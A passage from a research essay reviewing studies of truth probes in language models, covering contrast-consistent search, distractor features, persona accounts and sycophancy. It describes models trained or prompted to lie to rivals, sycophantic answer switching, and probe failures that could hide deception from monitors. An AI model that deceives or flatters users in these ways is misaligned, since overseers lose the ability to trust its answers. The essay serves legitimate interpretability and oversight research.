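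The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), against 56% for the ordinary cosine. This usefully corrects earlier claims that truth directions for different tasks have nothing in common. The result is less remarkable as a discovery, because the weighted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test sentences. If an empirical probe sorts empirical statements almost perfectly, and a definitional probe's scores on those statements closely follow the empirical probe's, the definitional probe must sort them well too. The R² of 0.98 confirms that the probes agree, but both could be detecting either truth or something that accompanies it.

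Ying and colleagues also separated general directions from specific ones. They trained a probe on all their data, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction correctly classified 85% of the logical statements and a higher share of the other kinds. After removing several of these general directions and others shared by only some kinds of statement, they could still find directions that worked for one kind and did little better than chance on the rest. They conclude that models encode truth along a spectrum, from directions that apply to all domains to directions that apply to only one.

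However, a direction that works for everything may not correspond to a single feature. If a model represented truth about cities and truth about arithmetic separately, a probe trained on both subjects could add the two signals and appear to have found truth in general. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, partly because shifting activations along the general direction did not improve the model's answers. The same doubt applies to *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which got robust transfer by training on more than 40 datasets. Transfer from a single kind of statement is stronger evidence of a single feature, because a probe trained only on definitions could not have learned to combine separate signals for ethics and logic.

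### Statements that take several steps

The widest transfer of this kind is from arithmetic to sentences about city locations. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and applied it to city sentences, including negated sentences and pairs joined by "and". Its average AUROC at layer 25 was 0.96. The sums and the city sentences have almost nothing in common except that each can be right or wrong, so the signal is clearly more general than any one topic.

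The decoded signal does not extend to everything the model can partly work out. Probes trained on simple city facts did much worse on sentences that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these five-city sentences scored 0.82 on them, but one trained on two-city versions scored only 0.57. With two cities, the model can compare two facts without really counting, and scores began to drop with lists of three. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three.

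The arithmetic failure may be weak evidence about whether the model has the concept of truth, since a person can have that concept and still be unable to do a sum in their head. In one version of the test, even a probe trained on three-operation expressions reached only 0.59 on new ones, so perhaps the model had not worked out the answer by the end of the sentence.

The failure on counting statements is harder to explain away. The counting probe's score of 0.82 indicates that the activations contain a good deal of information about whether the statement is correct, but this information does not lie along the direction that works for simple facts. People use a single idea of truth for "Munich is in Germany" and "exactly two of these cities are in Germany", so the decoded signal is narrower here than the human concept, unless the counting probe learned a shortcut, which Poulis and colleagues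 cannot rule out. They also tested only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and did not check whether the models could answer the questions. Negation became easier as models grew, so counting may too.

The text around a statement also affects the decoded signal. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, this gave a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. They used the ordinary cosine, so the angle alone is weak evidence, but probes trained without the question also performed much worse at some layers when the question was present. But the question improved transfer from sums to city facts, raising the average AUROC for single sums to 1.0.

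This resembles the difference between judging that snow is white and judging that "snow is white" is true. A model asked whether a statement is correct has to give a verdict, which merely reading the statement doesn't require. The change in direction suggests that the model may represent the two situations differently, which would be evidence against a single feature for both.

Results on longer texts are also mixed. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions for statements with and without added context in four models. The directions were roughly at right angles in early layers but converged in the middle ones, and context generally pushed true and false statements further apart. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations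 that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. The second result may have more to do with where the probe is applied than with what the model represents, since the signal at the end of a conversation need not show whether each earlier sentence was true.

### What the model knows

A probe cannot detect a fact the model never learned. Vicidomini tried to measure how the signal depends on knowledge, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each set of pairs, he compared two ways of reading the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one using only the single direction along which the pairs differed most and the other using a full linear probe trained on the labels.

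| Sentence pairs | Single direction | Full linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from two different sources | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model reliably reproduced the common facts, but it correctly completed only 32% of the sentences in a sample from the source of the obscure pairs. Vicidomini concludes that the signal's dimensionality depends on the model's knowledge, with truth about familiar facts lying along one direction and truth about unfamiliar facts spread over several.

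The gap shows only that the most prominent difference between true and false sentences isn't the best one for sorting them, because a full linear probe is also a weighted sum and so also reads activations along one direction. The increase from 0.051 to 0.062 is also small. Vicidomini reports that the gap shrinks within each family of models as knowledge grows, but his results for 14 small models include exceptions, such as IBM's Granite family, where the model with more knowledge had a slightly larger gap. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) provides more direct evidence for several dimensions. It identifies a set of directions that each contribute to a model's ability to tell true statements from false ones.

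Any probe seems to work better on a model that knows more. Among the Qwen models, the full probe scored 0.762 on the model that completed 28% of the sentences correctly and 0.883 on the one that completed 40%. We would expect this if the signal records what the model takes to be true. The large gap for the mixed pairs fits Ying and colleagues' results, since a single direction can't be the best fit for several kinds of fact at once.

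Vicidomini's most relevant result for alignment by default is that different models arrange their truth directions similarly. He fitted a separate truth direction for each category of fact and compared how these directions were arranged in all 14 models. Agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models and averaged 0.798 after a correction for measurement noise. Two models trained without a larger teacher model agreed especially well with the others, contrary to his prediction that the similarity came from models learning from the same teacher. Wentworth's hypothesis would lead us to expect this sort of convergence. But all of these models learned from human writing, so the common arrangement could as easily reflect how people write about different subjects as the structure of the world.

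### Should "Frodo carried the One Ring" count as true?

The fictional statements show this ambiguity. Ying and colleagues count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and "Peter Pan can fly" as true. By Tarski's schema, "Peter Pan can fly" is true if and only if Peter Pan can fly, and Peter Pan does not exist. The prompt also didn't mention stories. The user asked for a fact, and the assistant replied with only the statement.

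In one respect, the result supports the claim that models share our concept. Most people would accept the sentence about Frodo in a quiz because they would take it to describe what happens in *The Lord of the Rings*. With "in *The Lord of the Rings*" added, the sentence is about a book and satisfies the schema. A model that treated every statement about Frodo as false would be using "true" more strictly than people do.

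We would also expect the signal to work on fictional statements if it had nothing to do with how things are. Frodo exists only in what Tolkien and later writers have written, so a record of what texts say would classify such statements perfectly. After Ying and colleagues removed the most general directions, definitional, empirical and fictional statements still shared other directions. A model could judge all three kinds largely by recalling what it has read. Success on fiction therefore shows that the signal applies to more kinds of statement, but not whether it tracks truth or agreement with what has been written.

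The scores also don't show whether the model treats fictional truths as true outright, because an AUROC for fictional statements compares them only with one another. The AUROC would be just as high if "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" scored below "Paris is in Australia", provided the Frodo statement scored above the false statements about Frodo.

People can switch between talking about a story and talking about real life. Someone who agrees that Peter Pan can fly will still deny that any real boy can. A better experiment would add "In the story" or "In real life" to the start of the same sentence and compare the probe's scores, on a single scale, with its scores for ordinary facts. If the model shared our concept, "In the story, Peter Pan can fly" should score about as high as "Paris is in France", and "In real life, Peter Pan can fly" should score low. If both Peter Pan sentences scored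 high, the probe would probably be responding to the familiar link between Peter Pan and flying.

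## Could the probe have found some other prominent feature instead of truth?

A probe that responds to the link between Peter Pan and flying has picked up a distractor feature instead of truth. This risk is greatest when a method looks for truth without sentences labeled true or false. The best-studied example is contrast-consistent search.

### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers would like to find out what information a model has about questions that people cannot answer, but nobody can supply labels for those questions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed using the logic of truth instead of labels. "Yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear question, so a truth feature should classify one as true and the other as false. Burns, Ye and colleagues thought that few other features in a model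 were likely to behave this way.

The method first turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then runs the model on both texts and records an activation for each. The two activations differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other is false. To remove the effect of the last word, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Burns and colleagues call this step normalisation.

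A linear probe then converts each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term measures confidence and is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. The pair (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, the pair (0.9, 0.2) has 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the pair (1, 0) has 0. The method then averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and outputs "yes" if the average is above 0.5.

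Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can separate true statements from false ones but does not determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, adding a series of wrongly answered questions to the prompt cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method therefore seemed to detect information about truth that the model's answers did not reflect. However, Burns and colleagues noticed that adding correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the drop may have come from the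 unusual prompt rather than from the model imitating mistakes.

Another result suggested that logical consistency mattered less than it seemed. Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the two activations in each pair. This method ignores consistency, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy.

### Why any yes-or-no property can pass the test

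Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Their first theorem starts with any yes-or-no property of a question, however irrelevant. Let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not, and consider a probe with p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h*. Then:

- consistency: [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0;
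- confidence: min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0;
- answer: ½[*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*)] = *h*.

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is simply whether the question has the property. For example, take the property of beginning with "Are":

| Question | Correct answer | (p⁺, p⁻) for a truth probe | (p⁺, p⁻) for an "Are" probe |
|---|---|---|---|
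| Are cats mammals? | Yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Are spiders insects? | No | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Is Paris in Australia? | No | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Every pair of probabilities in the table has a loss of zero, even though the "Are" probe gets half the answers wrong. This is possible because the loss only compares the two answers to a question with each other, not with the facts.

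The second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe and any yes-or-no property, there is another probe with the same loss whose answers follow the property. This new probe replaces each probability *p* with 1 − *p* on the questions where the original probe's answer disagrees with the property. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2), which means "yes", becomes (0.1, 0.8), which means "no". The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence term favoured probabilities near 0 over those near 1, but with Farquhar and colleagues' correction it also stays the same.

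These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that they can be linear. The "Are" probe has to reverse its output depending on whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". A linear probe can do this only if the activations contain a direction for the combination of the two properties. We expect such a direction for truth, because the fact that cats are mammals, combined with the answer "Yes", makes the whole text true. For an arbitrary property, only experiments can show whether the direction exists.

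### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran these experiments on three models: Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model; T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; and a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They compared contrast-consistent search with PCA and k-means, which sorts activations into two clusters. They ran each method 50 times from different random starting points.

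The first experiment used film reviews. Each contrast pair contained the same review twice, once followed by the claim that its sentiment was positive and once by the claim that it was negative. In Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews well. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did a substantial number of the contrast-consistent probes, some of them perfectly.

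Which feature stands out most depends on the model and the task. On a task that involved identifying the topic of a passage, PCA and k-means did well in Chinchilla despite the added words, and the T5 model trained on instructions was more resistant to them.

Real datasets don't contain the word "banana" at random, so the next experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and it included her opinion of each review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The question "What do you think?" came next, followed by "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". In Chinchilla and T5-11B, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, even when the prompt included her opinion only once. The T5 model trained on instructions showed a similar pattern only when the prompt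 repeated her opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the feature may register only whether two words match. This is a simpler explanation than supposing that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes. Suppose Alice thinks a review is positive. Only the text ending in "positive" then repeats her word. A probe that outputs 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch has no loss, and its answer always agrees with Alice's opinion. This would be true even if the model did not represent Alice as a person with opinions.

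Word matching cannot explain the results of the next experiment, in which the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. The task was to choose between two topics for a passage, such as "company" and "animal". The prompt first gave examples in which Alice answered correctly except about companies, and explained that she gives wrong answers there because she dislikes capitalism. In Chinchilla, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topics, and so did the probes on the instruction-tuned T5 model.

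This experiment is weaker evidence that the probe missed truth than it first appears, because each text in the final contrast pair ends by reporting that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". Taken literally, that is a claim about Alice. If she always gives the wrong answer about companies, the text in which she gives the wrong answer is the true one. A probe that predicted Alice's answers could therefore have been tracking the truth of the sentence as written. Farquhar and colleagues count these predictions as errors because they wanted to find out what the model knew about the passage. Their result still shows that a low loss doesn't determine which question the probe's output answers.

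The last of these experiments added no distractor and instead compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The plain prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The second began with instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, particularly PCA and k-means, did poorly with the plain prompt and better with the other two. The differences were less systematic in the T5 models.

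Farquhar and colleagues argue that these instructions should be irrelevant to a method that detects knowledge, which seems too strong. An instruction to avoid myths could change whether the model works out the correct answer, and no probe can read an answer that the model has not worked out. Burns and colleagues had already said that their method requires the model to have worked out the answer. The result does show a practical problem, because without labels a researcher would have no principled way to choose among the three prompts, and the choice affects the answers.

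Contrast-consistent search and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Only contrast-consistent search uses the logic of negation, so both probably succeed mostly by finding whatever is prominent in the differences between the paired texts.

### Flattery, politics and toxicity

More recent tests have used distractors that occur in ordinary data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested unsupervised probes and other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One of the other methods was an "easy-to-hard" probe, which is trained on labelled examples of an easy task and then tested on a harder one. The easy task used the "x is larger than y" sentences from Marks and Tegmark.

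In one test, each prompt contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, and the claim that the first was better. Canavan and colleagues then added a sentence saying that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. They call this a sycophancy feature because it invites the model to defer to someone else's view. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to depend on how prominent the distractor is to the model.

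Another test used political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, in a dataset where accuracy was uncorrelated with left-wing or right-wing leaning. Every method tracked political leaning when the prompt was about leaning. When the prompt was about factual correctness, every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy, except for those that combined many PCA directions. Similarly, on comments from news sites, almost every method tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was only about sexual explicitness.

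The political result is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to extract truth from a model, because the distractor was already in the data and the prompt explicitly asked for truth. But judging these statements takes detailed knowledge of politics, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not have much. If the model often doesn't know whether a claim is correct, the claim's political leaning will stand out more easily. The experiment shows that a probe can find a more prominent feature even when the prompt asks about truth, but not how often this would happen with facts the model knows well.

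The easy-to-hard probe failed even though it had labels. It may have learned a shortcut from the wording of the "larger than" sentences, and that shortcut didn't work elsewhere. Canavan and colleagues tried adding other sets of true and false sentences, but this made little difference in preliminary tests on the mathematics problems.

Technical fixes have had limited success. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, so that a distractor shared by a whole cluster would cancel out. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer, and it did not appreciably help. Combining many PCA directions avoided the political distractor but not the toxicity one. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates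 the search so that it also gives a rough measure of how well a dataset isolates a single feature. That measure could warn a researcher that several features are competing, but it could not confirm that the feature the probe found was truth.

A probe's confidence does not show that it has found truth. Using Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as the claim that the law should recognise a right to bear arms. They wanted extreme scores for the mathematics and middling scores for the value judgements, but the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were about equally confident on both. In a summary of the work, they report that one prompting-based method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Such errors could go unnoticed where people have no labels to check against.

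### What labels can fix

Nearly all of these failures involve probes found without using labels for the task. In the Banana and Shed experiment, the added word was random, so a probe that followed it would contradict the label on about half the reviews. Training with labels would penalize such a probe, however prominent the word was. More generally, a distractor can mislead a probe trained with labels only to the extent that it correlates with those labels.

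Farquhar and colleagues report that a probe trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, which suggests that the correct answer was still decodable alongside the distractor. However, they measured the probe's accuracy on its training examples, which a probe with thousands of weights can partly memorise. Their plots of Chinchilla's activations are better evidence. The activations divided most visibly by Alice's opinion, but within each of those groups the positive and negative reviews still formed subgroups, so the activations encoded the review's sentiment as well as the distractor.

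Labels also helped in the tests by Canavan and colleagues. When they labelled the political value judgements as halfway between true and false, a probe learned to separate those judgements from the mathematics. Labels from an unrelated task were sometimes enough. The easy-to-hard probe, trained only on comparisons of numbers, distinguished safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter model. No other method got above 0.75 when at least 99% of the training commands were safe. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached 0.67.

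Marks and Tegmark, Ying and colleagues, and most other researchers use probes that learn from labelled statements, so the strongest objection to contrast-consistent search does not directly apply to them. But labels cannot distinguish truth from another property that matches them equally well.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

In September 2026, Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a simple game. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1, and then someone asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival:

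| Who asks | True bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in all of them, so a probe for one would have the same labels and weights as a probe for the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More conversations with allies would not help, because they would have the same ambiguity.

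With rivals, the prescribed answer is the false one, so the probe's AUROCs for detecting the truth and the prescribed answer add up to 1. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train Google's Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied to every rival. The model answered in letters whose meaning changed each time, so a probe could not succeed by detecting which letter was coming. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

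When Jayabahu trained a new probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, it scored 1.000 on the same activations where the first probe had scored 0.006. The activations still contained the information, but the first probe had tracked a different property. Its low score alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the better choice of examples may not explain all of the improvement.

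Aliasing doesn't always lead a probe to the wrong property. In versions of Llama and Mistral that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained only on allies still tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In the models that lied reliably, such probes often worked at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* that probes could recover the correct answer from models trained to make systematic errors, and that middle layers usually worked best.

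A researcher cannot tell from the training data which kind of probe they have. Jayabahu tested two probes on a Llama model instructed to deceive rivals. Both classified every new ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations, one scored 0.986 for the truth and the other scored 0.080. The probes differed only in that they came from slightly different prompts. Both would have passed the usual check, which is to test a probe on new examples of the same kind.

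Training on both allies and rivals separates truth from the prescribed answer, but the successful probe may still have read a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. To test this, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit from a comparison between two quantities. A new probe on Gemma was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain as copying. But a direction that had worked perfectly on stated bits scored as low as 0.282 on inferred bits without retraining, so it did not track truth in both versions of the game.

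### Which distractors remain for ordinary truth probes

Jayabahu's game has the same structure as the early failures with negation. Affirmative sentences are like conversations with allies, because "Paris and France belong together" and "the sentence is true" have the same labels unless the sentence contains a "not". In both cases, the remedy was to add training examples where the two properties have different labels. This works well, but only for properties that researchers have thought of.

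Tests on the city sentences already rule out many other features for the best-designed probes. The wording of the sentences doesn't reveal which ones are true, negated sentences rule out a simple association between a city and a country, and transfer from sums to city sentences rules out anything specific to geography. Any other feature that passes all these tests would have to apply to almost as many subjects as truth does and follow much the same logic.

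A successful probe is therefore evidence that the activations contain something that agrees with truth across the examples tested. How well this supports the claim that the probe detects truth depends on the range of those examples. None of these experiments shows that a model lacks a concept of truth. A probe can follow Alice, a political leaning or a prescribed answer while the same activations also contain the correct answer, as the mixed-training probe on Gemma demonstrated, so a failure to find truth may reflect the search method as well as the model.

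The remaining candidates coincide with truth on almost any list of simple facts. Examples are being widely accepted and being what a reliable source would say. These properties also reverse under negation, as truth does, since people who accept a sentence reject its negation. Adding more simple facts, on any subject, would not separate them from truth.

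## Could the signal be a model of who is speaking?

It is not obvious why a language model should have a truth signal. The model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, whether or not the text is correct, and nobody tells it which statements are true. If a misconception is common enough, repeating it is often the best prediction.

What looks like a truth signal might be only an estimate of how reliable the source is. A page from a public health agency will probably continue with accurate statements about vaccines, and a page from a conspiracy site with inaccurate ones, so a network that can tell the two sources apart will predict both pages better.

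### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They call each source of text an agent, and a cluster of agents with shared traits a persona. No agent is right about everything, so a network that learned about each agent separately would have no general representation of reliability. But if reliable agents resemble one another, for example by writing formally and agreeing on many facts, the network can learn to recognise them as a group. It can then continue a text as a member of that group would, even on a new subject. By "truthful", they mean consistent with what most experts accept.

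If a model infers a persona from context, researchers should be able to predict whether its answer will be truthful before it answers. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. Linear probes on the model's activations for the question alone predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The score rose as the model processed more of the question, and probes on the finished answer did only slightly better.

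Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probes detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it. For example, a question about which blood type makes people outgoing sounds like it came from someone who believes that blood type affects personality. But the probes may instead have detected which questions are hard for Alpaca. They beat chance within five of the six largest topic categories, so they were not relying on topic alone. However, questions on the same topic can still differ in difficulty.

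In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality does not help a model judge whether one cold day disproves climate change, so the training must have changed something more general. A quarter of the training data was enough for the full improvement, which suggests that Alpaca already had a truthful way of answering and that training only made it use this more often.

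Training on ordinary trivia questions did not have this effect, so practice at answering questions does not explain it. However, Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could improve by learning to reject the assumption behind a question. On a separate set of misconceptions, human judges found that training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that a habit carries over to new material is therefore stronger for answering falsely than for answering truthfully.

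### Truthful and untruthful agents in an arithmetic world

Real training text is too messy to show where such habits come from, so Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on artificial arithmetic data. They gave each operator two meanings and picked one at random to be the true one. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, a truthful agent usually writes that 3 and 2 give 5, while an untruthful agent usually writes that they give 1. The agent's name comes before each equation.

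In one version, two agents were truthful about nearly everything and two were untruthful about nearly everything. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. Joshi and colleagues then trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the network would answer truthfully, and tested them on the other half. When the truthful agents formed a group, the probes did better and their performance varied much less from run to run.

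The networks' own answers showed a similar pattern. When there was a truthful group, a network trained on an agent's truthful answers for three operators predicted truthful answers from that agent on a fourth. Without the group, it predicted false answers even from the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

Joshi and colleagues trained two probes on the network's activations just before it answered, one to find the true answer and the other to find the false one. Each probe had to identify the first digit on which the two answers differ. The true-answer probe was right 92% to 100% of the time and the false-answer probe 79% to 96%, depending on the agent. Control probes for the answers to unrelated operations scored below 50%. The network therefore seems to have computed both answers whichever agent was speaking, then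 produced the one that suited that agent. If large language models do the same, they contain information about the facts as well as about the speaker, and a probe could find either.

But in the version with two truthful and two untruthful agents, only the researchers' choice of name made one of the answers "true". If they had swapped the labels, the training data would have had the same structure. The network could learn that agents come in two groups, but not which group should be called truthful. Sorting speakers into groups is therefore not enough for a concept of truth.

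Joshi and colleagues argue that their experiments show only that models can group truthful agents by some shared feature, which may be superficial. Without knowing what that feature is, they say, it would be hard to conclude that language models have robustly learned what is truthful.

### A truth signal without a speaker

The one-layer model of Ravfogel and colleagues has no named agents and no differences in style. Each training example consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random.

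Suppose the model has memorised the facts and now has to predict Churchill's nationality. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give "British" a probability of about ρ. If it checks the first pair against its memory, it can do better. After "Paris", it can be certain of "British". After "Rome", the next attribute will be random, so it should spread its bets. With a large number of possible attributes, the check reduces the average prediction error by

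H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is the amount of information, in bits, contained in knowing whether an example is true or false. The gain is 1 bit if half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even that small gain was enough for a truth signal to develop.

The model performs the check by cancellation. When it reads "the capital of France", it adds a stored copy of "Paris" to its activation. When it reads the attribute given in the text, it subtracts that attribute. It does something similar with the subjects. If the attribute is "Paris", the contributions cancel, but if it is "Rome", then "Paris" and "Rome" remain with opposite signs, as do "France" and "Italy".

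The model then rescales the activation to a fixed length, as most language models do. Suppose that the part of the activation that points towards "British" and each leftover piece all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. After a true pair, nothing is left over and the "British" part keeps its length of 1. After a false pair, four pieces are left over, so the total length is √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24 and rescaling shrinks the "British" part to about 0.45. The model is therefore more confident after a true statement than after a false one. The rescaling also lets a linear probe separate true examples from false ones.

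In a version where the model learned all its parameters and 99% of the examples were true, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches but did not develop a linear truth signal until about 7,500. No such signal developed when all the examples were true and detecting falsehoods could not improve the model's predictions.

Ravfogel and colleagues present their account as a simple way to make the persona hypothesis precise, but the two accounts differ in what information the model needs. In a persona account, the model can identify an unreliable speaker by name or style and then predict false statements. In Ravfogel and colleagues' account, it can identify an unreliable passage only by detecting that a statement contradicts what it has memorised.

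This difference matters for the city sentences that researchers use to train probes. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia" have the same style, so a model could infer an unreliable speaker from the second only by registering that Paris is not in Australia. Even if the probe responds to an estimate of the speaker's reliability, the model must first compare the sentence with the facts to form that estimate, so the speaker cannot fully explain the probe's response to these sentences.

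It is less certain that this check is useful for real text. Ravfogel and colleagues examined 2,913 articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. However, such labels usually record what the article says about an event, so a true sentence like "The bridge did not collapse" can supply a "false" event. The result may show only that negative statements cluster.

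Their test on Llama-3-8B is more convincing. When a factual sentence followed two false sentences instead of two true ones, the model's probability for the correct ending fell by a factor of about 4.5. Earlier falsehoods therefore do make a full-sized model more likely to predict another, as both accounts imply.

### What happens when the speaker has a reason to be wrong

To find out whether probes detect what is true or who is speaking, we need cases where the two would give different results. Ying and colleagues provide two kinds of case. The first is sycophancy, where a model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. They asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a biography of an expert user and the answer that user preferred. In a sycophantic case, the model might first choose A, then switch to D because the user preferred D.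 In the matching honest case, the user preferred A and the model kept its answer.

When the original answer was correct, the honest reply is true and the sycophantic one is false, so a perfect truth probe should score close to 1. The probes trained on simple facts scored about 0.55. Results were similar whether Ying and colleagues selected questions the model had answered correctly or questions it had answered confidently.

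We would expect this score if the probes tracked whether a credible speaker endorsed the answer, because the expert user endorses it in both cases. We would also expect it if the probes could not detect whether an answer like "(D)" is true, since that depends on a list of options earlier in the text. The model also gave in more often when it was less confident in its answer, so its truth signal may be weak on these questions. We cannot tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

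A comparison with base models makes the last two explanations less likely to be complete. In another set of tests, probes trained on facts scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter base model but 0.62 in the chat model. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the scores were 0.74 and 0.59. Training as an assistant seems to move a model's representation of sycophantic answers away from its representation of ordinary falsehoods. In two Qwen models, however, the difference appeared only when Ying and colleagues constrained the probes' weights more strongly, so its size depends on the method.

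The other case begins with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." A true or false statement follows. Probes trained on ordinary facts again scored about 0.55, but the number means something different here because of the way Ying and colleagues labelled the data. A dishonest person should say false things, so they count a true statement as the lie:

| Statement after the instruction | Literally true? | Counts as a lie? |
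|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |

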